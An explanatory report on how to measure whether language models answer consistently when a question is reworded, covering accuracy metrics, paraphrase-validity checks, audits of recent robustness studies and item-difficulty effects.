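# Measuring whether a language model's answer survives rewording: valid paraphrases, sample sizes and errors in the test set

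## What is measured when one question is asked in many wordings?

Researchers usually test large language models, the programs behind chatbots, with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with recorded answers. Each question appears once, in its author's wording, and the score is the share of correct replies. A paraphrase test puts the same question to the model in several wordings and counts how often the reply stays correct. In 2019, Gan and Ng reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and saw accuracy drop substantially. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe that result in *Same Question, Different Answers* before presenting their own tests of 13 newer models.

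Take a factual question whose accepted answer is W, and four other ways to ask it:

- What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?
- Which symbol stands for tungsten in the periodic table?
- How do chemists abbreviate tungsten?
- Tungsten's chemical symbol is what?
- I need the symbol for the element tungsten. What is it?

Suppose a model replies "W" to four of these and "Tu" to the one about abbreviation. A benchmark would record a success if it used only the first wording and a failure if it used only the third. Readers couldn't tell from either score that another wording would reverse the result.

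A single correct answer rules out only a model that fails on every wording. A model that succeeds on 60% of wordings will still pass a one-wording test six times in ten. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, ask whether the model would have received the same credit if someone had written the test question differently. They add that a wrong answer is just as hard to interpret. A child who fails a word problem about 7 + 7 may have misunderstood the story or may be unable to do the sum.

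Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, original and reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model answered 76.3% of the questions correctly in the original wording, but only 58.5% correctly in every wording tried. It therefore gave a wrong answer, or didn't attempt one, in at least one rewording of about 23% of the questions it had originally answered correctly (own calculation). It also correctly answered at least one rewording of 44.8% of the questions it had originally missed.

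### The stability probability and its population

An *item* is one test question with its accepted answer, and a *wording* is one version of the item's text, including the original. An item's *perturbation set* is the set of its wordings that researchers give the model, and k is the number of wordings in that set, here five. The *generator* is the person, program or language model that writes the new wordings.

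Asking one question in many wordings estimates its *stability probability*, θ, which is the chance that the model answers correctly on a wording drawn at random from a stated population of valid wordings. A wording is valid if someone can still answer it and the recorded answer is still correct (the next section covers how to check this). Four correct answers out of five give an estimate of 0.8 for θ, but the true value depends on all the wordings in the population, most of which nobody has tried.

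The value of θ depends on the stated population of rewordings, and no single population gives a true value that the others approximate. The population might be everything one generator would produce from one instruction, or the questions that real users type, with their mistakes and missing words. If a model answers correctly on 95% of carefully edited rewordings of an item and on 70% of hastily typed ones, its θ is 0.95 for the first population, 0.70 for the second, and 0.825 for an equal mixture of the two.

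Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each family of changes. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, lost 6.49 percentage points on average under the worst word-level change (typos, extra spaces and the like) and 0.38 points under the worst paraphrase. GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.32 and 5.66 points. Taking the worst case tends to produce larger losses for families with more changes, since they have more chances to include a damaging one, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap for Claude. The paraphrase results alone would suggest that surface form hardly affects Claude's accuracy.

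Even among careful paraphrases, a model's measured consistency can depend on whether people or machines wrote them. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 everyday inference problems, then used two automatic generators to reword the same problems. One author checked all the results by hand. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was more consistent on the machine-written wordings in three of the four datasets. The human wordings also differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. We can infer little about current systems from the size of the difference in such an old model, but the source of the paraphrases still matters when testing newer ones.

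Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their automatically generated and filtered paraphrases do not cover the variety of real conversation, and they call their results conservative lower bounds on instability. That is plausible, and the RoBERTa comparison mostly supports it. But it is still an assumption about what users type, because the perturbation sets came from GPT-4.1-mini rather than from a sample of user questions.

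Claiming robustness only to the rewrites tested is safer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of which of two problems a model deals with first, used one rewrite by Gemini 3.8 Flash for each of 285 prompts and kept the 262 that passed its checks. It found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models. The paper claims robustness to these rewrites and states that this does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

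### From single items to a test score

When a test has several wordings of each item, accuracy can be calculated in more than one way. *Average accuracy* is the share of correct answers over all wordings of all items. *Strict accuracy*, which is usually what papers mean by "robust accuracy", is the share of items that the model answers correctly on every wording tested. *Any-wording accuracy* is the share that it answers correctly on at least one. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues report 73.7% average accuracy, 58.5% strict and 85.7% any-wording. The average is close to the 76.3% on the original wordings, so a reader who saw only those two numbers would probably conclude that wording hardly matters.

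Strict and any-wording accuracy also depend on k, the number of wordings. Adding a wording can lower strict accuracy but never raise it, while any-wording accuracy can only rise or stay the same. A strict score from five wordings is therefore not comparable with one from ten.

Faghih and colleagues interpret any-wording accuracy as a measure of latent knowledge, meaning facts the model has but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model must write out an answer freely. This seems reasonable for a question like the symbol for tungsten, but it fails for multiple choice. A model that guesses independently among four options on each of five wordings will pick the right one at least once 76% of the time (own calculation).

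*Paraphrastic consistency*, or P_C, comes from Srikanth and colleagues and asks about pairs of wordings. Draw two wordings of the same item at random. P_C is the chance that the model gets both right or both wrong. For an item with stability probability θ, the chance of two correct answers is θ², and the chance of two wrong ones is (1 − θ)². Averaging over items, which the symbol E denotes, gives

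P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

Multiplying out the squares gives the second form. Here θ(1 − θ) is the chance that the first answer is right and the second is wrong, and the factor of 2 includes the opposite order.

P_C does not depend on whether the consistent answer is correct. A model that fails every item on every wording has a P_C of 1. The lowest possible P_C depends on average accuracy A. It is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which occurs when every item has the same θ. This minimum is 0.68 at 80% accuracy and about 0.98 at 99%. A P_C of 0.98 is therefore excellent for a model with 80% accuracy but the worst possible for one with 99%, so P_C can only be interpreted alongside accuracy.

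### Five items at 80 percent

Srikanth and colleagues illustrate the difference with imaginary models that all score 80%. The table below shows four such models, each tested on five items with five wordings per item. The first two are the extremes. The first model gets four items right in every wording and one item wrong in every wording. The second gets every item right in four of its five wordings.

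| Correct answers per item, out of five | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy | P_C | Within-item variance | Between-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0.872 | 0.064 | 0.096 |
| 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0.808 | 0.096 | 0.064 |

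*Own calculation. It treats each observed share as the item's θ, a shortcut that biases the result when k is small.*

In the first case, the 20% of errors all come from one item that the model cannot answer in any wording. In the second, every error depends on the wording, so a user who rephrased the question would probably get the right answer. The two models would tie on a leaderboard that reported the average.

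The third and fourth cases have the same values on all three accuracy measures but differ in P_C. Strict accuracy counts an item as failed whether the model misses one wording or four, and any-wording accuracy counts it as passed whether the model gets one wording right or several. P_C depends on how many wordings the model gets right. It is lowest for items whose θ is near one half, where a second wording is most likely to reverse the first result.

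### How much of the variation comes from wording

The last two columns of the table split the variance in correctness into two parts. Score every answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and call the score R. Its variance over all answers is A(1 − A), or 0.16 at 80% accuracy. By the law of total variance,

Var(R) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first term is the *within-item* part, the average variance among wordings of the same item. The second is the *between-item* part, which arises because some items are harder for the model than others. P_C equals 1 minus twice the within-item part, so either can be calculated from the other. Dividing the within-item part by the total gives the share of the variance that comes from changing the wording. In the table, this share ranges from 0% to 100% while the average accuracy stays the same.

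Romanou and colleagues estimated this share for recent models, using typos, padding characters and added context as well as paraphrases. It was more than about 25% for the two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and roughly half for most of the open-weight models, which included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. They ran each prompt once, so some of the within-item variance may come from chance differences between runs, and they therefore describe their figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

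For a rough comparison, Faghih and colleagues report a 0.10 chance that GPT-4.1's answers to two wordings of the same TruthfulQA question receive different labels (correct, incorrect or not attempted). Merging the last two labels can only increase agreement, so P_C is at least about 0.90, and the within-item share is at most about a quarter (own calculation). The two studies used different tests and kinds of rewording, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

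The results in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) only appear to contradict both, because they concern the mean score over many items, whereas the split above concerns single answers. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the mean score, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Flips on separate items largely cancel in the mean. Messing also varied the instructions around each question while requiring the question text to stay the same, so these wordings come from a different population than the five about tungsten.

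Changes to individual labels can cancel out almost completely in the average score. When Faghih and colleagues ran Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open-weight model from 2025, on TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wordings and when they took the most common label across all wordings of each question. Yet that label differed from the one for the original wording on 23.1% of the questions. This matters to someone relying on the answer to one particular question, though perhaps not to someone choosing between models on their average score.

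### What can spoil the estimate

All of these measures assume that when a model's answer changes from right to wrong, it does so in response to a fair rewording, but the rewording may not be fair. If a generator replaces "tungsten" with "titanium", the wording is invalid, and a model that correctly answers "Ti" is marked wrong. If the generator writes "wolfram", an older name for tungsten, the accepted answer is still W, but the question now hints at it because "wolfram" starts with that letter. Other rewordings make a question harder without changing its meaning.

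A test can have too few wordings even when all of them are valid. A model with a θ of 0.5 gets exactly four out of five right about 16% of the time, and a model with a θ of 0.95 does so about 20% of the time (own calculation, assuming independent draws). The tungsten result therefore barely distinguishes a model that is right half the time from one that is almost always right.

The generator or the grader can also introduce bias. A generator that produces mostly plain, standard phrasing covers only some of the wordings that users write, and asking it for more wordings does not correct this. The grader, which for free-form answers is often another language model, adds its own errors. Messing had three models judge the safety of 141 responses from systems including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the mean rating.

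Graders are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of each judging prompt. Human annotators rated the variants as highly equivalent (76 out of 100), but the model judges' verdicts agreed poorly across variants. If small differences in the text a grader receives change its verdicts, a model that gives the same answer to all five tungsten questions can still be scored as unstable.

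## When do two wordings ask the same question?

Researchers who build perturbation sets often require more than validity (the wording can still be answered, and the recorded answer still holds), but their requirements differ. Faghih and colleagues want every rewording to be semantically identical to the original, whereas Srikanth and colleagues allow small added details. The choice of requirements determines which wordings enter the set, and therefore which population θ describes. It also affects what we can conclude when a model gets one wording right and another wrong.

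### Four standards, from strict to loose

Under the strictest standard, full synonymy, two questions are the same if they would have the same correct answer however the facts had turned out, and if they take the same things for granted. "What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?" and "Tungsten's chemical symbol is what?" clearly meet this standard. If chemists had settled on "Tu", that would be the correct answer to both. "How do chemists abbreviate tungsten?" is less clear, because chemists might have had an informal abbreviation as well as an official symbol. Many natural rewordings are probably a little doubtful in this way.

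Entailment in both directions is a slightly looser test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Questions are neither true nor false, so to apply this test by hand, we can turn each question into a statement with a gap, such as "The chemical symbol for tungsten is X". Two questions match if the same values of X make both statements true. We have to check both directions because "X was president of France in 2010" entails "X was president of France", but the shorter statement is also true of people who held the office in other years. People who judge entailment usually allow ordinary background knowledge, so "the element with atomic number 74" could replace "tungsten", although the two phrases don't mean the same thing.

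Srikanth and colleagues loosened the requirement further for their everyday inference problems. In one kind of problem, the reader gets a premise, a hypothesis and then an update, and has to say whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. Only the update changes in a rewording. They call the new text a *label-preserving paraphrase* if it meets three conditions:

- The correct answer (the label) stays the same.
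- The new text does not contradict the parts of the problem that stay fixed.
- It remains consistent with the situation that the original text evokes.

In their example, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, the hypothesis is that he is smiling, and the update is "The man got a discount." They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a replacement. The new sentence adds a percentage and a coupon, but it supports the hypothesis for the same reason.

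Romanou and colleagues use the loosest standard of the four. They accept a change to a question if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to answer it is lost. Differences in style or formality matter only if they affect the answer. This standard is almost the same as the definition of a valid wording.

The table applies the four standards to some hard cases.

| Original and rewording | Full synonymy | Entailment both ways | Label-preserving | Same answer, no needed information lost |
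|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many planets in the solar system have more than two known moons?" becomes "… at least two known moons?" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The same question becomes "… more than ten known moons?" | fails | fails | arguable | passes |
| "Who was president of France in 2010?" becomes "Who was president of France?" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" becomes "What harm does swallowing chewing gum do?" | fails | fails | arguable | passes |
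| "The man got a discount" becomes "The man saved 10% with a coupon" | fails | fails | passes | passes |

*Own application of the standards. Only the last example comes from a paper.*

The planet question shows that the loosest standard can accept a rewording that asks something different. Four planets have more than two known moons, and the same four have more than ten. The recorded answer is therefore still correct when "two" becomes "ten", and the new question contains everything needed to answer it, so the rewording passes. Romanou and colleagues would presumably not want it in a perturbation set, but their definition doesn't exclude it. Changing "more than two" to "at least two" adds Mars and makes the answer five, so every standard rejects that rewording.

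Dropping a date usually changes the question. If "Who was president of France in 2010?" loses its year, Nicolas Sarkozy and François Mitterrand are both correct answers, but a grader whose answer key lists only Sarkozy would mark Mitterrand wrong. Sometimes the date is redundant, though. "Which mission first landed people on the Moon, in July 1969?" has the same answer without its last three words, because there was only one first landing. A rule such as "never drop a date" would therefore discard some valid wordings.

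The chewing-gum case is more awkward. Suppose the recorded answer says that the gum normally passes through the body harmlessly. That answer is still correct when someone asks what harm the gum does, so the rewording passes under the loosest standard. But unlike the original, the new question falsely assumes that there is some harm, so it also tests whether a model will accept that assumption and invent one.

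If a model answers two fully synonymous wordings differently, its answers contradict each other. But if the wordings merely share a recorded answer, a flip from right to wrong may occur because the model lacks a fact that only one of them requires. For example, it could have learned that Mars has two moons but not whether Neptune has more than ten. It would be a mistake to score that flip as sensitivity to wording.

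The strict standards have a drawback too, since they exclude many natural ways of posing the same problem. The grocery-store problem could as easily have used "coupon" as "discount", so the looser standard seems right for Srikanth and colleagues, who care about how else an item might have been phrased. It would be wrong for a researcher who wants to show that a model contradicts itself.

Their looser standard also needs careful checking, because whether a paraphrase is "consistent with the situation" is hard to test mechanically. To build their dataset, ParaNLU, they trained groups of simple classifiers on random portions of the source datasets and classed as easy the problems that these classifiers reliably got right. They then selected both easy and hard problems, so that the results would not depend on one kind. Crowdworkers rewrote the target sentences, and the team validated both these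 paraphrases and machine-written ones by hand. Their paper prints rejected crowdworker paraphrases next to accepted ones, which helps readers see what they counted as valid.

### How each kind of check works, and where it fails

*Human annotation* means showing people the original and the rewording and asking whether the two match. The result depends on what the annotators are asked. Faghih and colleagues asked whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", while Romanou and colleagues asked whether the original answer could still be given reliably. The same careful annotator could reject the coupon sentence under the first instruction and accept it under the second. Researchers usually have several people label the same pairs and report how often they agree, often with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. High agreement shows that the annotators understood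 the task in the same way, but not that the instruction set a suitable standard.

Checking paraphrases by hand is slow and expensive, so most teams leave most of it to a *language-model judge*, which reads both texts and returns a verdict or a score. The most informative test of such judges is in *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025), which searched for paraphrases that make image models fail. These models receive a picture and a description, such as "the youngest person", and mark the matching part of the picture. The team labelled 310 pairs of original and reworded descriptions by hand, then had two language models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, decide which rewordings were valid.

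With a short yes-or-no prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid rewordings, but only 48% of the rewordings it accepted were valid. The published percentages imply that 111 of the 310 pairs were valid and that the model accepted 116 of the 199 invalid ones, or 58% (own calculation). The team then wrote detailed instructions with ten worked examples and a five-point scale, and counted only a score of five as acceptance, which lowered the share of invalid rewordings accepted to 47%. Adding two filters, one for capitalisation and final punctuation and one for embedding similarity (explained below), lowered it to 23%. The complete setup also rejected 15% of the valid rewordings.

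Some of the accepted rewordings are hard to interpret. One replaced "the sauce" with a description of a somewhat fluid component that is spread over the plate and is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, which could also describe oil or dressing. Another replaced "the youngest person" with the individual who would stand closest to the beginning if everyone in the image lined up in order of birth. This most naturally describes the oldest person, because the first person in such a line is the one born first. Zinkovich and colleagues present it as an example of excessive wordiness, but the change in meaning seems to be a worse problem.

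Two features of the experiment make the judges look worse than they would on an ordinary perturbation set. Zinkovich and colleagues counted a rewording as invalid if it changed a capital letter or the final punctuation mark. Few other researchers would apply this rule, and a judge has little reason to infer it from a short prompt. They also sampled from the output of methods designed to make models fail, which produce many broken sentences. In their best setup, about a third of the accepted rewordings were still invalid. If 95% of the candidates had been valid, the same acceptance rates would have left only about 1.4% invalid (own calculation). A judge's performance on one collection of candidates is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a filtered set built from another.

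Stricter judging also discards valid rewordings. With the short prompt and both filters, Nemotron accepted only about 9% (own calculation) of the invalid rewordings, but it rejected 40% of the valid ones. The discarded wordings are probably the more unusual ones, and if so, the perturbation set represents a narrower population of wordings than intended.

An *entailment classifier* is a smaller model trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It gives each label a probability. To test for entailment in both directions, researchers run it twice, swapping the sentences the second time. If a rewording drops a date, the test should fail in one direction, because the sentence without the date does not entail the one with it. The training pairs are mostly statements, so judging whether one question entails another is an unusual task for the classifier,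 and its probabilities may partly reflect how similar the two texts are.

*Embedding similarity* is the cheapest of the four checks. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts about similar things receive vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two questions' embedding vectors equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Setting a minimum similarity works reasonably well for removing rewordings whose meaning is far from the original. Zinkovich and colleagues used it this way, with a minimum of 0.825 that they chose empirically. It is much less suited to detecting small changes in wording that have a large effect on meaning. For example, replacing "more than two" with "at least two" in an otherwise identical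 question would probably give almost the same vector.

Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between their originals and all their altered versions except the paraphrases, and they treat this as evidence that the meaning stayed the same. The evidence is weak because an average over thousands of texts would hardly change if a few of them had lost a "not". The calculation also left out the paraphrases, where the meaning had the most room to change.

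In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues re-examined two methods of attacking language models by swapping words for synonyms. The swaps often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the team raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgements and enforced better grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A year later, the paper on AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial language tests, reported that around 90% of the examples from existing attack methods either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well as models.

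An attack keeps the wordings on which a model fails, and broken wordings easily make a model fail. The rates from 2020 and 2021 therefore don't apply to paraphrases written without regard to the model's answers. But they are a reason to first check the wordings that the model got wrong.

### A three-stage pipeline

Faghih and colleagues combined several of these checks into a pipeline in which each stage removes a different kind of wording.

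GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, rewrites each question under instructions to keep its meaning, intent and sentiment. Because a model tends to produce similar paraphrases when given only these instructions, each request also includes a cue. Some cues are structural, such as reordering the clauses, switching between active and passive voice, using safe synonyms or compressing the sentence slightly. Others specify a tone, such as formal, casual, polite or inquisitive. One structural cue is to avoid repeating key nouns where this sounds natural. This will produce variety, but it also encourages replacements like "the element with atomic number 74", which require extra knowledge.

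*A limit on lexical overlap.* The next stage removes rewordings that are too similar to the original. It divides the number of words the two texts share by the length of the shorter text, and keeps a rewording only if the result is below 0.8. The original tungsten question has seven words. "Which symbol stands for tungsten in the periodic table?" shares four of them, for an overlap of 0.57, and "How do chemists abbreviate tungsten?" has an overlap of 0.20, so the filter keeps both. It would discard "Tungsten's chemical symbol is what?", which has an overlap of at least 0.80 however the possessive is split, and "I need the symbol for the element tungsten. What is it?", which has an overlap of 0.86 (own calculations), although both are valid rewordings.

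This stage checks that the wording differs, not that the meaning is the same, but it also catches some errors. If a generator only deletes words, every word of the shorter text also occurs in the longer one, and the overlap is 1. This stage would therefore remove the French president question without its date. It would also remove the planet question with one number changed and the tungsten question with "titanium" in place of "tungsten". It misses errors in thorough rewrites, such as the chewing-gum question that presupposes harm, which has an overlap of only 0.43, and the coupon sentence, which has 0.60 (own calculations).

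GPT-4.1-mini is then prompted to judge whether the candidate has the same intent and meaning as the original, with no constraints added or removed. It must also consider whether the two questions could replace each other in the same context, carry the same assumptions and have the same answer. It must reply with one word, yes or no. These criteria are close to full synonymy, and a judge that followed them would reject both the chewing-gum question and the coupon sentence.

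Separately, the entailment classifier bart-large-mnli tests whether the original and the candidate each entail the other, with a threshold of 0.75. A candidate must pass both the judge and the classifier to be kept.

GPT-4.1-mini both writes the paraphrases and judges them, so if it misreads an ambiguous question while rewriting it, it may well misread it the same way while judging and accept a faulty paraphrase. The entailment classifier gives some independent protection, but this is limited because it was trained mainly on statements. Human annotators agreed with the pipeline on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and adding a second judge did not change the main findings, so the weakness does not seem to have been serious here. A team that copies the design could still avoid most of the risk by using a judge from a different developer.

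### What the published audits covered

An audit checks a sample of finished wordings to see how many are invalid. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all crucial information. Readers can easily mistake this for a result about paraphrases.

Their audit covered four kinds of word-level change: typos, deleting common words, merging words and splitting words. According to the paper's main text, the model-based check covered all perturbation types, but according to the appendix it covered only these four, which the team considered most likely to damage meaning. GPT-5 judged 100 samples of each change on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all, and found five failures. These came from only two benchmarks and two kinds of change, and they involved logical expressions, words that relate quantities, mathematical notation or scientific constants. For instance, splitting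 "greater than" can alter the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can leave the relation between two numbers unclear.

Three expert annotators answered the same yes-or-no question about 35 samples for each combination, or 840 pairs in total (own calculation). They agreed with one another 89.2% of the time and with GPT-5 94.0% of the time. Romanou and colleagues take this as evidence that the judgement is well defined and that GPT-5 makes it reliably.

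These agreement figures are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.2%. Two parties can disagree on a yes-or-no label only if one of them reports a loss of information. GPT-5 reported almost none, so if it treated the experts' samples like the others, nearly all of the 6% disagreement must be cases where the experts reported a loss and GPT-5 did not. The experts' failure rate would then be roughly 6%, about thirty times the reported 0.2% (own calculation). This is an inference, because the paper gives no failure rate for the experts, and it would be wrong if the agreement figures describe a different set of labels. But the experts must have reported a fair number of problems to disagree with each other as often as they did.

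GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the paraphrases, and three AI experts rated their quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. To make sure that the raters used the whole scale, the team mixed in a few deliberately poor paraphrases. The ratings are encouraging, but they don't establish that the paraphrases are valid. A rater could give a fluent paraphrase a 4 without noticing that it had lost a condition on which the answer depends, because the scale doesn't measure whether the answer stays the same.

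GPT-4o also scored the paraphrases it had written. Its scores matched the human raters' rounded average 83% of the time, and the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.447. A modest correlation isn't surprising when almost every paraphrase receives a high rating, because the scores vary little. But these results don't show whether GPT-4o would notice the rare bad paraphrase, which is the main reason to use a judge.

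For agents, which are language models that carry out requests by calling software tools, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats two texts as equivalent if both lead to the same correct tool call. GPT-5-mini wrote the paraphrases and GPT-4o-mini the typos. A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, scored random samples of the pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. The samples contained 50 pairs each for typos, reworded requests and reworded tool descriptions, and 46 pairs for reworded descriptions of a tool's parameters (the values it needs as input). The average scores ranged from 4.72 to 5.00, and no pair scored 2 or lower.

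One pair that received full marks reworded "What day is it today?" as "What is the date today?" GPT-5.4's explanation was that the same date lookup would serve both. The pair is valid in a test that scores only the tool call, but not in one that scores the reply, because "Wednesday" answers the first question and "the 7th" answers the second. Anyone who reuses these paraphrases to measure the stability of written answers would therefore include an invalid pair with a perfect score.

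The cut-off matters here too. Zhou and colleagues defined a score of 3 as meaning that a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous, but counted only scores of 1 and 2 as a shift in intent. The low-scoring pairs they print include three of the 46 parameter descriptions and one of the 50 typo samples, each with a score of 3. In one of the parameter descriptions, "standard deviation" had become "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that took the new description literally would pass the wrong number to the tool. In the typo sample, the generator had misspelled the names of a patient and a doctor, although it had been told to leave proper nouns alone. At least some of these four would fail under the standard of Romanou and colleagues. The audit has no human labels, and a sample of about 50 is too small to rule out an invalid rate of several percent.

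An invalid paraphrase that goes unnoticed affects some scores more than others. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for a whole task, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", but not the individual items. One annotator checked all the automatically generated paraphrases by hand and removed the bad ones, and a second annotator checked a portion of them. A bad instruction that they missed would have little effect on an average over many items and instructions. Strict accuracy on reworded questions is much more sensitive to such errors, because a single invalid wording is enough to make a stable item count as a failure.

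## Can a rewording keep the meaning and change the difficulty?

A rewording can pass every validity check and still be harder than the original. "Of the letters that chemists use as symbols for elements, which one, standing alone, denotes tungsten?" has the same meaning and answer as "What is the chemical symbol for tungsten?", but it takes longer to understand, and some people who know the symbol would probably get it wrong. A *difficulty shift* is a change in an item's difficulty caused by a rewording that keeps its meaning and answer. If a model answers the short question correctly and the long one wrongly, the model may be unusually sensitive to wording, or the long question may be harder for everyone.

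### Difficulty as test theory defines it

Test theory defines difficulty by who can solve an item, so a question full of long words is easy if nearly everyone gets it right. Item response theory, the standard framework for analysing exams, places solvers and items on a single scale. Each solver has an ability and each item has a difficulty. The harder the item, the more ability a student needs to have a good chance of answering it, as *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) explains. The simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model, which gives the chance of a correct answer as

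P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

P is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty. If we plot P against ability, a harder item has the same curve, shifted right. For multiple-choice tests, a common extension adds a guessing parameter, which keeps P from falling below the success rate of blind guessing.

The table shows how a rewording that raises an item's difficulty by 0.5 would affect models of different strength, and compares this with the effect of an invalid wording.

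| Chance of success on the original | On a valid wording harder by 0.5 | Points lost | On an invalid wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 8 | near 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 12 | near 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | near 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 | near 0 |

*Own calculation, without guessing. The last column assumes that the model answers the altered question and that the grader still expects the old answer.*

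The difficulty shift lowers a middling model's accuracy by 12 points and a strong model's by about 1 point. The strong model's error rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, so the shift is still visible when comparing error rates instead of accuracy. The invalid wording, which replaces "tungsten" with "titanium", lowers the stronger model's accuracy more. A model that is better at chemistry will answer "Ti" more reliably, which is marked wrong, and its accuracy on the original wording was higher to begin with.

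### Telling a harder wording from a broken one

Researchers can tell a harder rewording from an invalid one by giving the original and reworded items to models of widely different strength. They estimate each model's ability from the rest of the benchmark and see how success on the rewording changes with ability. If the rewording is valid but harder, weaker models do worse on it than on the original, while the strongest still succeed. If it is invalid, the strongest models fail too, sometimes more often than the weak ones.

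Exam boards already use a simple form of this test, the point-biserial correlation, which compares success on one item with the total score. A negative value means weaker students did better on the item than stronger ones. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, gave computer-generated versions of 50 exam questions to 2,218 final-year medical students in the UK. They reviewed every item that had a negative correlation or that few students answered correctly, and found two questions with two correct answers each. But the review missed another question whose generated versions also allowed more than one correct answer, which the team found only when they read each version.

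The test can miss invalid wordings for language models as well. A model that saw the benchmark during training may give the recorded answer even when the rewording no longer supports it. A capable model may also guess what the writer meant. If a rewording drops the year from "Who was president of France in 2010?", many strong models could still answer "Sarkozy", and the rewording would look valid but slightly harder. The test can also make the opposite mistake, because a valid but very hard wording will look invalid until someone builds a model that can solve it. Low success among strong models is therefore a good reason to read a wording, but not a good reason to delete it without reading it.

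### How wording makes a question harder or easier

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report early figures for language models in *Paraphrase and Solve*. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The model paraphrased each problem once, then attempted each version 40 times. They measured a wording's difficulty for that model by the *solve rate*, the share of attempts that were correct.

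The solve rate rose by more than 25 points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13%. With 40 attempts at each version, chance alone would produce gaps that large for at most about 2% of problems (own calculation). The model is old and the percentages probably don't carry over to current models, but the paper's examples show several ways wording can matter.

Resolving an ambiguity can make a problem much easier. In one problem, Jenna has four roommates, the electricity bill is $100 a month, and the question is how much each roommate pays per year if they divide it equally. The recorded answer is $240, which assumes five payers. GPT-3.5-turbo mostly answered $300, as if only the four roommates paid, and its solve rate was 15%. With a paraphrase in which Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", the solve rate rose to 95%. The original wording was arguably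 at fault, since a reader could do the arithmetic correctly and still answer $300.

The order of clauses may matter too. A problem about kitchen helpers began with a garbled sentence and ended with its question. The paraphrase removed the garbled sentence and put the question first, and the solve rate rose from 20% to 80%. We can't tell which change helped.

Length has no consistent effect in these examples. A geometry problem about a star drawn on a clock face became easier when the paraphrase left out a worked illustration of how to draw it (5% to 50%), while a problem about buying roses became easier when the paraphrase was longer and more explicit (0% to 55%). Rare words should usually make a question harder because they also test vocabulary. For instance, someone who knows the symbol for tungsten may not know the word "glyph".

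Some of the changes would hardly affect a person. In one algebra problem, the paraphrase changed a few words and used a different typesetting command for the fractions, and the solve rate rose from 20% to 65%. Zhou and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell by inspection what makes a paraphrase good.

Their examples of paraphrases that lowered the solve rate include both difficulty shifts and what look like invalid wordings. In one original, Howie buys two cupcakes for each of 27 people, and the answer is 54. The paraphrase says he wants "an equal amount of cupcakes" for everyone but omits that each person gets two. The solve rate fell from 80% to 25%, and the most common answer became 27. Another original asks about the row that starts with 1 and 6 in Pascal's triangle, a triangular table of numbers. The paraphrase doesn't make clear that the question is about a single row, and the solve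 rate fell from 70% to 10%.

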